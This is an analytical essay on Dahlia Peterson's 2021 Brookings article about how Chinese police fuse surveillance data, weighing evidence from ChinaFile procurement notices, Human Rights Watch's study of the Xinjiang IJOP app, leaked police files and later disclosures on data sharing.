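# Dahlia Peterson on how China uses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data

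## What Peterson argued and what data fusion means

Data fusion is the merging of separate datasets about the same people, vehicles or places, so that someone can search and analyse them together. Police in China have pursued it since about 2000, with records that range from camera footage and phone identifiers to hotel registrations. Dahlia Peterson, then a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote about this effort in *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published the article on 23 September 2021 in TechStream, its technology-policy outlet. Peterson (2021) argued that the Chinese authorities learn little from single data streams, and that the police learn about a person mainly by merging them.

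Peterson also argued that data fusion works less well than its designers intend, because Chinese offices keep incomplete data in incompatible systems and share it poorly. She added that US sanctions mostly target companies whose products supply data to the fused systems, so they may miss the fusion itself.

Peterson's main claim, as she worded it, is a little too strong, because police can learn plenty from some data streams alone. One of her examples is the "anti-terrorism sword", a device that plugs into a phone and downloads its contents. The Intercept (2021) had found evidence of its extensive use in a police database covering Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. An officer who has read someone's messages can learn about that person without a second dataset. The claim fits much better when the data comes without a name, such as a face on a street camera or a number that a passing phone transmits.

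According to CSET, Peterson studied Chinese predictive policing and face, voice and gait recognition there, and later became its State Department Fellow. She had earlier worked for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and for the Foreign Commercial Service at the US embassy in Beijing. In June 2022 she and the analyst Samantha Hoffman published *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, on the use of surveillance technology in China and elsewhere.

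Much of the 2021 article comes from a policy brief Peterson wrote a year earlier, *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson 2020). The brief described Sharp Eyes, a national programme that extended urban camera networks to the countryside; Police Cloud, a set of provincial police computing centres; and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which flags residents of Xinjiang for police to investigate. It also reported that video data remained siloed and that provinces shared little with each other or with the central authorities, a problem Chinese officials call "data islands" or "information islands". The article repeats almost unchanged the brief's line about human inefficiency, unreliable basic data and incompatible datasets, for which the brief cites a 2018 newspaper essay by Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch. Much of the brief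 was about COVID-19, which Peterson thought had made Chinese surveillance look respectable, and about what democracies could offer instead. The 2021 article leaves out the pandemic and focuses on how data is joined.

### How separate records become one

The data comes from many sources besides cameras. Peterson listed accounts on the messaging app WeChat, e-commerce data, medical histories and hotel records. Authorities can also use WiFi sniffers, which intercept identifying numbers from nearby phones. ChinaFile, an online magazine that analysed Chinese government purchasing records in 2020, found that local authorities in Guangdong, Gansu, Beijing and several other places had sought to buy them. Some data is still entered by hand. In Xinjiang, officials on home visits type residents' details, including height and blood type, into an app, as researchers found when they reverse engineered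 it for Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

A computer can merge two of these records only if both contain something that points to the same person. The best such pointer in China is the number on the national identity card. People need the card for many public and private services, so a great many records carry the number from the start, and a hotel registration is one of them. Other records need an extra step:

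- **Phones.** One number identifies the handset (the IMEI), another the subscriber (the IMSI), and a third the device's network hardware (the MAC address). None of them is a name. The police need something else, such as a phone company's customer list, to get from the number to an identity card.
- **Vehicles.** A licence plate leads through the vehicle register to the owner, who may not be the driver.
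- **Faces.** Here there is no number to look up. Software measures how closely a new image resembles stored photographs and accepts a match above some threshold. Police can set the threshold low and catch more of the people they want, along with more strangers, or set it high and miss some of both.

A record that identifies a person is more useful if it also includes a place and time. Because a camera has a fixed position, each match places a person at a known location at a given minute, and a series of matches traces their movements. Peterson described systems that lay mapping data over live video for this purpose. In 2017, police in a district of Harbin wanted to buy what their purchase notice called an orbit analysis module. According to ChinaFile, it was to display a target's daily travels so that officers could spot anything abnormal and intervene early.

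Police can then compare tracks with one another. The Harbin notice also included a request for software to connect people who had stayed at the same hotel, used the same internet café or taken the same plane. *China* (2017), Human Rights Watch's report on police "big data" systems, describes a system in Jinan, Shandong province, that let officers search for anyone who had gone to an internet café with a person of concern more than twice, or had travelled with that person twice. The travel threshold is low enough that two colleagues who take the same train to work could meet it within a day, depending on how the software defines travelling together. The system then draws the results as a map of relationships, which is a large part of what Chinese police mean by "visualization" (可视化).

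In the last step, the system sends a message to an officer, and the rule that triggers it can be crude. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP appears to run on simple if-then rules, such as one that flags a driver for investigation if they are not the car's registered owner. The difficult part is linking the camera data, vehicle register and identity records to the right people. Once that is done, a simple rule is enough to send an officer to someone's door. The officer's answers then go back into the system as new data.

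A more recent system shows most of these steps on one screen. In May 2026, *Sharp Eyes*, by the pseudonymous security researcher NetAskari, described an unsecured web dashboard built for the police of Zhangjiakou, a winter-sports area near Beijing. An operator could open a foreigner's record and see their train carriage and seat number, hotel stays, hospital visits, photographs from the face-recognition system for ski passes, and a graph of their contacts. The dashboard was a demonstration with no live data feed, although it held real passport and phone details of foreign journalists. Every person in it had the same "risk level" of 63%, which looks like a placeholder. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) called it a "massive data-fusion effort", which fairly describes what the designers wanted. However, a demonstration cannot establish that police in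 Zhangjiakou or anywhere else can routinely do all this.

### An invented example

In this invented example, Li lives in one city and travels to another, where three devices or offices record something about him.

| Time | Record | What it contains | How it leads to Li's identity card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Bus-station camera | A face | Resembles Li's card photograph closely enough to pass the threshold |
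| 14:02 | WiFi sniffer below the camera | A phone identifier | Phone company's customer list |
| 19:40 | Hotel register | Li's identity-card number | Directly |

By joining a picture of a stranger, a string of digits and the name of a hotel guest, the police learn that Li arrived by bus at about two o'clock, that he was carrying his own phone, and where he is sleeping tonight. A second guest, Zhao, has petitioned the government about a land dispute. Petitioners are among the "focus personnel", the police label for people singled out for closer monitoring. The software finds that Li and Zhao have now stayed at the same hotel twice, links them and sends a message to the nearest police station.

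Suppose instead that Li never left home, and the man at the bus station only looked like him. There is no phone or hotel record this time, but one false face match still places Li in a city he has not visited. Zhao got off the same bus, so the software counts a shared journey. It already had one for the pair, so it now links them as associates. An officer visits Li and logs the visit. Li's record now contains a trip, an associate and a police inquiry, all from one mistaken match, and Zhao's record has gained an associate too. If someone later deletes the face match, the other entries will remain unless the software has kept track of which ones depended on it.

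Small error rates also compound when a conclusion depends on several matches. If it needs three matches, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are correct only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Fusion can also catch mistakes. Li's phone was at home all afternoon, so a system that compared its location with the face match would have found a contradiction. But someone has to build in that comparison. A simple rule like those Human Rights Watch found in the IJOP uses the joined record without checking it.

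Correct matches can do harm in the same way. Human Rights Watch quoted a Chinese newspaper's account of a man named Mai, who checked into a hotel in Shandong at 12:54 on 17 September 2015. An automatic text message sent officers to see him, apparently because he had a record of drug use. They then discovered that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security", and monitored him more closely. The newspaper presented this as a success. Nothing in the account suggests that any record was wrong, or that Mai had done anything that day other than check into the hotel.

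### From work units to Skynet

Peterson traced these systems back to paper records. After 1949 the Communist Party watched people through the work unit (*danwei*), the household registration system (*hukou*) and secret political files (*dang'an*). The work unit employed its members, housed them and provided their social services. It also kept a file on each of them, with information from colleagues and neighbours. In a sense, the file was already a fused record, because one office saw most of a person's life. Economic reform from 1979 broke this up. People changed jobs and moved to other cities, leaving information about themselves scattered across offices and companies that had no common file.

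Peterson's article goes almost directly from the paper methods to Skynet, a 2005 programme of cameras in urban public places, and then to Sharp Eyes and Police Cloud, which both date from 2015. Her 2020 brief adds a stage between the paper methods and Skynet. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, began the Golden Shield Project, which many people outside China know only for internet censorship. Human Rights Watch describes it as an attempt to link police forces through "integrated information platforms" and break down the silos between them. This supports Peterson's case, because it shows that Chinese police wanted data fusion well before they had good face recognition, and so not as a by-product of better cameras. They were still working on the same silos two decades later, which suggests that the obstacle was never mainly a shortage of technology.

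### Where her evidence came from

Peterson worked mostly from other people's research and did not compile a procurement dataset for the article. She relied on ChinaFile for the official effort to join up unshared data. Its reporters had analysed some 76,000 procurement notices, which publicly announce what government offices want to buy or have bought, and related documents. Her account of Police Cloud comes from Human Rights Watch's 2017 report, and her account of phone-reading devices comes from The Intercept. Her description of how local platforms match faces and vehicles against public and private video comes from *China Digital Cable TV*, a Chinese trade journal.

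She also cited the scholars Huirong Chen and Sheena Chestnut Greitens on the government's attempts at reform. Their thesis is close to the one she presented to policymakers. Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, point out that researchers have concentrated on how states collect information, whereas Chinese officials adopted high-tech platforms to deal with offices' failure to integrate the information they already had.

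The endnotes of the 2020 brief cite Human Rights Watch for the behaviour that the IJOP treats as suspicious, such as using WhatsApp or too much electricity. They cite a series that Peterson and Joshua Rudolph wrote for the website China Digital Times, which CSET dates to 2019, for Sharp Eyes in the city of Linyi, where the programme began. Peterson was therefore drawing partly on her own research on this programme.

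These sources overlap more than the length of the list suggests. The 2017 report on Police Cloud dealt mainly with Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin, because police there had published their tender documents. ChinaFile's reporters cited that report when they described Police Cloud, although they also found the term in later notices from other places. So when Peterson and ChinaFile agree about what Police Cloud is for, they are largely repeating one investigation of three places. Much of her other evidence on fusion outside Xinjiang also comes from documents in which officials described what they hoped to buy.

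## What procurement notices show about Sharp Eyes and unshared data

Most of those documents are procurement notices from ChinaFile's 2020 study, *State of Surveillance*. Its reporters could not report first-hand in China, so they collected notices from the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website where government and Party offices invite bids and announce the winners. ChinaFile kept only notices that contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera" or "Project Sharp Eyes", and whose purchaser was an office that monitors the public or oversees one that does.

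The search produced 76,375 notices, posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. One purchase can have separate notices for the invitation, the correction and the result, so the reporters also made a set of 22,061 notices announcing contract awards. Only about 7,000 of the 76,375 came with supplementary documents, and only several hundred included a long explanation of why the office wanted the equipment. ChinaFile took its detailed case studies from those several hundred.

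The totals are probably too low, because offices do not post every purchase and sometimes take notices down. Xinjiang is underrepresented, with only 176 notices, about 0.2% of the total, even though police there were building the most intensive surveillance in the country. ChinaFile suspects that officials deleted some Xinjiang notices after journalists wrote about them. Other errors push the count up. The smaller set may still contain a few duplicates, and the search term *ping'an*, part of the name of the Safe Cities camera programme, also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names.

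It is also hard to know whose views a notice reflects. Purchasing offices leave the bidding to middleman companies, which post the notices and compile the long attachments, so a passage that seems to give a police chief's views on surveillance may be a middleman's standard text. Two counties in Gansu, for example, used identical language to specify a system that would give everyone it caught on camera a daily risk score. A notice also shows only what an office wanted, or at best what it agreed to pay for. ChinaFile acknowledged this and treated the notices as a guide to what officials intended.

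### How Sharp Eyes is meant to join data

The nine Party and government bodies behind Sharp Eyes wanted cameras to cover all "key public areas" by the end of 2020, and wanted all of those cameras networked. The networking target matters more for data fusion, because footage stored only on a recorder in a shop is of little use in a police computer system.

In the design Peterson described, local authorities collect video from public and private cameras, number plates from traffic cameras, and "virtual identities" such as phone numbers, MAC addresses and WeChat accounts. They add mapping data and send everything to a "societal resource integration platform", which gives the police video from non-police cameras in places such as hotels, shops and schools. The platform also matches faces and vehicles across the public and private footage. According to a notice from Fujian, officials there hoped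 WiFi sniffers would reveal virtual identities including people's accounts on the messaging services QQ and WeChat and the shopping site Taobao.

Joining all this data requires common formats. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a police-data handbook, published by Tsinghua University in 2018, that treats shared protocols, interfaces and database layouts as the groundwork for Sharp Eyes. The handbook also has a scheme for reducing each person to one hash value, a short code computed from several identifiers, so that even someone without a national identity number has a single entry to search for. This would make searches faster, but an ordinary hash changes if any of its inputs changes, so police would still need to work out which identifiers belong to the same person before they could compute it.

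The most detailed plan in ChinaFile's study comes from Shawan, a county of just over 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang. In 2017 its government published a 200-page feasibility study as part of a procurement notice. Shawan had 484 cameras, which fed several separate systems. The planners judged these too few to meet the central government's 2015 requirements, and they complained that shops, housing compounds and even other government offices had not installed enough cameras. They proposed 4,791 networked high-definition cameras, about one for every 42 residents. Only 70 would be facial recognition units, 50 of them in mosques.

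The proposed system spanned three levels of administration (township, county and prefecture) and three network layers: the public internet, a private video network and the police intranet. A hotel's camera is presumably on the public internet and police files are on the intranet, so footage has to cross between them before anyone can compare a guest's face with a police blacklist. The societal resource integration platform was meant to transfer this footage, drawing on hotels, internet cafés, petrol stations, schools, hospitals, bicycle rental points and street-front shops.

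Shawan listed the project's budget as zero, but ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* explains that the supplementary documents put the cost at 105.1 million renminbi, which a public-private partnership was to pay. A count of official spending would therefore miss the whole project. The plan also doesn't show how much of it the partnership built.

Peterson wrote that societal resource integration platforms "exist in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces". She did not name the four, but the number matches ChinaFile's list, which has Shandong, Fujian, Heilongjiang and Shanxi, as well as Beijing. However, ChinaFile reported that notices from these places mentioned a need for such a platform, and its example from Xinjiang is the Shawan plan. If ChinaFile was her source, "exist" is too strong, because its evidence shows only that officials in at least six places wanted a platform.

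### What buyers wanted the data for

Police in Xiangfang, the Harbin district that sought the orbit analysis module, wanted several other modules in the same 2017 purchase. A "key person control" module would combine a person's phone information, railway tickets and hotel stays. A "fund analysis" module would use bank card numbers and transactions to reconstruct someone's international financial relationships. These requests are demanding, but they mostly involve looking up and joining records, which computers do well if the records are good.

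The police wanted to train the "terrorist and violent person prediction" module on old case files and then have it "classify and make predictions about all people". Even a very good classifier would struggle with this, because attackers are so rare. If five people in a district of 500,000 will commit an attack, software that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else gives the police about 5,000 innocent people to investigate. Adding more datasets helps only if they greatly reduce that 1%. ChinaFile also quoted Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who thought companies competing for such contracts were likely to exaggerate what their products could predict.

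Police still buy similar profiling software. Zheng reported that police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract in 2025 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System".

Peterson added that Sharp Eyes relies on people as well as data fusion. In Linyi, where the programme began, the local government upgraded residents' cable television boxes so they could watch surveillance feeds at home and report crimes with a button on the remote control. The Ministry of Justice's slogan was "remote control in hand, safety in heart." Elsewhere, residents receive video and public-security information through mobile apps, which assigned groups of households can use to report crimes. Staff in command centres review footage, take the reports and dispatch police.

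A neighbour who recognises a man on the screen already knows his name, so identifying him doesn't require a face-matching system or any other match between datasets. Some of what Sharp Eyes achieves may therefore not depend on data fusion, and an observer who sees police arrive quickly cannot tell which part of the system led to the response.

### Information islands

Peterson traced information islands to human inefficiency, poor basic data and incompatible systems. According to NetAskari, some of the data was bad because many regional police officers lacked the training to enter it properly. A mistyped phone number can link a record to the wrong person or leave it unlinked.

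Peterson also distinguished vertical from horizontal data sharing. Data moves vertically when a county police bureau sends it to the provincial police, and horizontally when the bureau exchanges it with the county's hospitals or with police in the next province. She reported scholars' finding that the bodies meant to integrate data horizontally lack data because it stays within the vertical hierarchies. The structure of Chinese government makes this likely, since a county police bureau answers both to the county's leaders and to the police above it. The county therefore cannot always decide on its own who sees police records.

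ChinaFile found officials trying to share data both between levels of government and across databases. Police in Gansu wanted provincial, city and county officers to have access to the same information. Shishan, a township in Guangdong, was building an interface that would give users access to several databases with one log-in. Beijing's plan was by far the largest. In 2019, the city sought to complete a Sharp Eyes Video Sharing and Exchange Platform for footage from different departments' cameras. The platform would start with about 200,000 cameras and have room for up to one million. It would keep footage for at least 30 days, and some of it for 90.

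Peterson used the Beijing platform as an example of better data fusion, but sharing footage is only a first step. Access to another department's cameras lets an officer see more streets, but it does not identify the people on them.

The number of buyers helps explain why the data islands formed. More than 8,500 separate state and Party agencies are listed as buyers in the roughly 22,000 awarded contracts. According to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, about 65% were police, while others included urban management offices and the Party commissions that supervise the police and courts. Even the Ministry of Public Security and its branches keep separate databases for fugitives, the general population and the "floating population" of people living away from their registered home. ChinaFile concluded that the most sophisticated tracking system may lose track of a person who crosses a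 county line. The agencies' equipment can still work together if they all follow the same technical standard, and ChinaFile found references to such standards in notices from around the country.

Data sharing faces a political obstacle as well as a technical one. In *Information capacity and social order*, Chen and Greitens argue that integration platforms strengthen local government by making officials more accountable within the bureaucracy and by helping the authorities defuse protest. That accountability gives some officials a reason to resist sharing data, even in a common file format, because a county office finds it harder to play down a riot or exaggerate a success if its superiors can see the raw data.

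Peterson listed several reforms aimed at the problem. The national informatisation plan for 2016–2020 described information islands in detail and called for systems that connect ministries and departments. In 2017 the Party asked local governments to set up comprehensive information platforms, which Peterson thought were probably similar to those under Sharp Eyes. Following Chen and Greitens, she also included the 2017 National Intelligence Law and the 2017–18 reorganisation of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. These two fit the list only loosely, because they were meant to integrate security authorities, and agencies under one command can still keep incompatible databases. At the local level, *China's Cloud Governance* (Lin, Wang and Tsai, 2022) describes new "big data bureaus" that built sharing platforms for government departments.

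Observers already disagreed about whether any of this worked when ChinaFile published. Maya Wang told ChinaFile that Human Rights Watch had documented purchases of Police Cloud equipment but knew much less about "whether or not the integration has happened". Samantha Hoffman, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and later Peterson's co-author, warned against reading the fragmentation as "all chaos". She saw a great deal of standardisation and projects that would take years or decades. "It's not going to be perfect from day one", she said, but it could still be effective.

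Wang and Hoffman disagree less than they seem to, and Wang herself saw a drive towards standardisation. Wang was right on the evidence available in 2020, because purchase records cannot show that two databases exchange data. Hoffman's argument was about where things were heading, which would take time to test.

### Whether sharing has improved

Later evidence supports some of Hoffman's optimism about the technology, though officials still complain about the same barriers. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that integration now reaches beyond single cities to whole provinces and, in two regions, across provincial borders. The first region was Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, followed by Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. He therefore concludes that the Party can monitor more than 20% of the population "via a single pair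 of screens".

That figure is the share of China's population that lives in the two regions. It does not measure how many of those residents have records that the authorities have joined. Weber writes that cities and provinces bought systems from different firms, that these systems are not always interoperable, and that police software often does not work with other services in the same city. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials before it reaches Beijing. Weber also writes that in 2024 the authorities in Henan used cameras and drones to watch students' night-time cycle rides to Kaifeng for weeks, but were still surprised when tens of thousands of people joined in.

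In June 2025 the central government issued its first regulations devoted to sharing government data, which took effect on 1 August. According to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025), they forbid departments to collect data again if they can do their work with shared data, and provide for one integrated national system. China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying that sharing had been "seriously constrained". The ministry blamed divided authority within hierarchies, barriers between departments and mismatched technical standards. It also said that offices were unwilling to share, or did not dare to. Peterson gave nearly the same diagnosis four years earlier, though the ministry was describing government data in general rather than police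 data.

Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, describes a further plan, from June 2026, for datasets to train AI models in 19 sectors, including public security. It follows a principle dating from 2015, "physically distributed but logically centralized" management, which broadly means that data can stay in different places while the state manages it as one system. One of Hoffman's examples of data scattered across many authorities is the social credit system. She calls progress on it "uneven" and expects improvement to continue step by step, much as she did in 2020.

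In December 2025 the Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission in Songjiang, a suburban district of Shanghai, sought a contractor to run its data centre for a year, for up to 3.46 million renminbi. The tender, *平安松江信息中心数据运行服务项目(2026 年度)* (2025), is better evidence than a plan like Shawan's, because the district wants to maintain a network it already has. The network grew out of Sharp Eyes work that began in 2017. Through it, the commission shares data horizontally with the district police, including about 40,000 video feeds and 25,000 feeds of images and related data.

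Maintaining the system takes a lot of manual work. The contractor's staff must remove duplicate records by hand, merge others, and link people in "key groups" to events, places and one another. They must also check the picture quality of some 40,000 cameras one by one every week. The commission requires at least four people for the service that includes these checks. If four people each spent a 40-hour week only on these checks, they would have about 14 seconds for each camera.

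The Shanghai police describe similar problems in *服务需求* ("Service requirements"), an undated specification for a new data-management system. The requirements include large language models and AI agents, which suggests that the document is recent. Some data still enters the existing system by manual copying, staff coordinate much of the work offline, and the tools connect poorly. The system is also weak at checking whether copies of data on different networks match. The police may have somewhat overstated these problems to justify a new system. But Shanghai is one of China's richest cities, and police in poorer places are unlikely to be far ahead.

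## What police software and documents show about fusion in use

Police software and internal files come closer than purchase notices to showing what officers do with joined data. But police can collect data without joining it, or join it without being able to predict anything from it. The evidence on the three systems Peterson described is good for the IJOP, weaker for Police Cloud and very thin for the Tianshan Anti-terrorism Cloud, which belongs to a paramilitary force.

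### The app that officials carry

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the IJOP's mobile app in early 2018 and reverse engineered it between January 2018 and February 2019 with help from Cure53, a security company in Berlin. The researchers rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code behind others. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so the screens held no residents' data, and the central system remained "largely a black box". The app is excellent evidence of what officials had to collect and fairly good evidence of which records the system joined, but it cannot show whether the system flagged the right people.

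Officials use the app to enter personal details, report anything suspicious and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sends them. The details include a person's political affiliation, bank account, relatives and car, including its colour. Officials also record whether the person uses any of 51 suspicious internet tools, most of them foreign messaging apps such as Telegram and Viber.

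In some situations, such as questioning someone on the street, officials must also say whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types". Human Rights Watch (2019) published the full list. Five types directly concern religion, including unofficial imams, people who went on the hajj without state permission and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The rest include people with more children than the law allows, people who know how to weld and make explosives, people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door, and a final type called "Other".

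Several of the types are based on mismatches between records. A household can qualify because its electricity meter number is missing, or because officials find more or fewer people at home than it reported. A person can qualify by using someone else's phone, identity card or car. The IJOP counts these mismatches against the resident instead of treating them as possible errors. Officials collect the meter numbers on home visits, so a careless official could apparently put a family under suspicion.

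The app also gives some idea of where data fusion stopped. When the system loses track of an identity card, it sends an official to find out why. The possible answers include "left the country", "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education". State offices should already have this information. Human Rights Watch drew a similar inference from the answer that someone "has left Xinjiang", which the IJOP would presumably not need if it were connected to police systems elsewhere in China. These answers suggest that even the IJOP had information islands, though they may exist only for records that arrive late.

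### From an alert to a detention

In one mission, the software alerts an official to a resident's unusual electricity use and provides the dates and the meter reading. The official visits and questions the resident, then picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation". The official also decides whether the police should investigate further.

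Other alerts come from checkpoints. Peterson described "data doors", which resemble airport metal detectors and stand at places such as malls and mosques. They recognise faces, verify identity cards and collect identifying numbers from phones. People know about the card check, but Human Rights Watch found that the doors read phones without their owners' knowledge. The doors are especially useful for data fusion because recording a phone's identifiers as its owner presents an identity card can link the phone to a name without a phone company's customer list.

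If a face, card or phone matches someone the system is looking for, the app instructs officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an orange alarm at a mall about a week after police released him from a detention centre. Police told him they updated the list every day and advised him to avoid public places.

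Police at checkpoints also use "anti-terrorism swords", devices that copy a phone's contents and compare its files with a list of banned material. The results go into the IJOP, according to The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021). In one week of April 2018, police in Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of Ürümqi with about 30,000 residents, searched 2,057 people this way and scanned 935 faces, and recorded no suspects in their report. Some residents of the city switched to older phones to avoid the searches, but the app's 36 types of people include those who have stopped using a smartphone.

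### What the leaked files add

A leaked spreadsheet lists more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the authorities sent to "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch, which analysed it in December 2020, is confident that all of them are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people native to Xinjiang. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of immediate relatives. Researchers called a foreign number on the list and reached the sister of a detainee they call Ms. T. The IJOP had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

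The system had evidently linked phone records to the right person, but Ms. T had only spoken to her sister. It flagged most people on the Aksu List in a similar way, through their communications, relatives or travelling companions. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those detainees of committing, inciting, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of someone else, such as a relative who had shared banned recordings.

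The list includes only people whom officials detained, so it doesn't show how many others the IJOP flagged and officials cleared. An official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that, with so many alerts to check, officials asked leading questions, such as whether a missing villager had been working in the fields, and entered the expected answer. The official also described arrest quotas, which officials met by detaining drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, neither an arrest nor a clearance is good evidence of whether an alert was right.

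The Intercept's database of day-to-day police records holds close to 250 million rows of data from Ürümqi and the surrounding area, including about 11 million text messages collected over 23 months and records of more than two million checkpoint stops. The company Landasoft built the software behind it, iTap. A screenshot from a police phone shows five possible matches for one face, the best rated 95.58% likely to be correct. The instruction beside it was to arrest the man if he was the right person and otherwise to collect information about him.

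The database also records a case in which police received an order from the IJOP to investigate a WeChat group because many of its members, who had been offered free travel, were relatives of prisoners. Police picked up one Uyghur man, who had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion", but they still confiscated his phone and had the community monitor him, apparently because of his sister's religious activities. He also now had a record in the police system.

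Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the files for The Intercept, thought they showed growing use of machine learning, and pointed to the face scans in Qidaowan. The scans are good evidence that police used AI to identify people, but much weaker evidence that the IJOP used machine learning to pick out suspects, since recognising a face doesn't require predicting what the person will do.

In 2023 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of another part of the same database, and its figures allow a rough test of one kind of alert. Ürümqi police had made residents install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compared the hashes of files on their phones with a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" items. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found listed files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

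More than half of the roughly 1,000 different files found were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Only 4% of the 1,400 phones, or about 56 phones out of 1.2 million, contained files that Human Rights Watch classed as calling for violence. There may be more among the 48% with files that nobody could identify. The matching probably worked well, because different files rarely have the same hash. But a match with the police list doesn't show whether the person who owns the file is dangerous.

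### Police Cloud and focus personnel

The IJOP may have spread beyond Xinjiang. According to a January 2020 procurement document, the state-owned military contractor that built the Xinjiang system also built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million renminbi. Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there were using it. Police Cloud covers far more of the country, but no one has analyzed its software in the same detail.

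In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security ordered police to share data and build provincial computing centres. Human Rights Watch worked out the centres' purpose from tenders published between that year and September 2017, and from press and academic reports. Police in Weihai, Shandong province, planned to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. The list included patients' names and illnesses, petitioners' names and complaints, social media usernames and the declared contents of parcels. Police in Xuzhou, Jiangsu province, were already buying transaction records from e-commerce companies, according to a state press article.

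Peterson wrote that the provincial centres "fuse" this data and that the system "supposedly" predicts threats. She was right to hedge about prediction, but she should have hedged about fusion too, because the report she relied on was based largely on tenders. Human Rights Watch was not entirely consistent either, writing that Police Cloud "scoops up" medical histories and supermarket memberships but mostly describing what the system "aims" to integrate.

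The best evidence of Police Cloud in use is a Shandong service called "Morning at 8", which messages officers' phones at eight each morning about focus personnel who have entered their area. Police went to the hotel where Mai, the man with a drug record, was staying after an alert from this service. The system had clearly combined a hotel registration with a police record, at least in his case. But the service had only looked up a name, and a newspaper that wants to praise the police will not choose a case in which the lookup failed.

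The ministry defines seven categories of focus personnel:

- petitioners
- people who "undermine stability"
- people involved in terrorism
- major criminals
- people involved with drugs
- wanted persons
- people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances"

Peterson wrote that Uyghurs fall under the label. In practice, local police can add ethnicity to the seven categories. The Tianjin tender described a system that could monitor "people of certain ethnicity" and "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang", and plot their homes and movements on a map. The Ürümqi database has a marker that groups Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts, but no marker for the Han majority. Nobody has a legal right to learn that they are on such a list or to challenge it.

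Human Rights Watch also gave reasons to doubt that Police Cloud worked as its buyers hoped. Academics had found that other agencies resisted giving data to the police, that officers on the ground collected incomplete information and that few officers knew how to analyse it. Two big-data experts doubted that police had enough data points to follow large numbers of people in real time. Predictions based on police records also reflect where police have been looking, a problem Human Rights Watch illustrated with American police software. If officers in Tianjin check Uyghurs more often than other people, they will record more about Uyghurs, and the software will direct officers to check Uyghurs even more.

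### The Tianshan Anti-terrorism Cloud

The Tianshan Anti-terrorism Cloud belongs to the People's Armed Police. Peterson writes that Cui Yinglong, a professor at the force's engineering university in Ürümqi, developed it in 2019 to warn soldiers of terrorist activity and support their decisions in combat. It learns from a database he helped build, which covers the methods, objectives and dates of attacks since 1990 and the organisations behind them.

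Peterson cautioned that "little information exists on the inner workings of the app", and wrote only that it was "apparently in active operational use". Her article does not identify a unit that uses the app, a warning it has issued or an attack it has helped to stop. The article supports the claim that researchers collected the data and built software on it, but the available evidence hardly supports a stronger word than "apparently" about the app's use.

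The claim that the system can "accurately depict" terrorists' religious and behavioural characteristics has even less support. Records of past attacks might help soldiers judge when and where to expect another. But to distinguish attackers from other people, software also needs data on people who have never attacked anyone, and Peterson's description mentions none. Chinese law also defines terrorism so broadly that the database may include people who did nothing violent.

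### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence mostly strengthens Peterson's case that police outside Xinjiang combine data. In December 2025, prompted by an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report on AI in Chinese surveillance, NetAskari described a police-data handbook with screenshots of software used by police in Hunan, an inland province. An officer could follow someone's hotel check-ins, trains and flights, see whom they had phoned, and receive a warning when a "high risk" person arrived. According to NetAskari, officers needed only a login and the right permissions, not a court order.

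NetAskari, who worked as a journalist in China, added that the system "often works remarkably well". Plainclothes police sometimes met him at the station or airport when he travelled to sensitive places. His experience is evidence that police use travel data, but meeting him didn't require much fusion, because someone who buys a train ticket with a passport gives the railway his name, destination and arrival time, and police need only pass that on.

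The Zhangjiakou dashboard is better evidence that data from separate sources was joined. It had entries for nearly 12,000 people, including more than 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been to the city, according to OODA Loop's *How China Keeps Tabs on Foreigners*. NetAskari recognised the journalists' photographs as ones that officials in Beijing take for visa renewals. The dashboard also appears to have identified some of these journalists in images from Zhangjiakou's ski-pass system. If so, someone had joined a government file from Beijing with images from a leisure company's cameras in another province.

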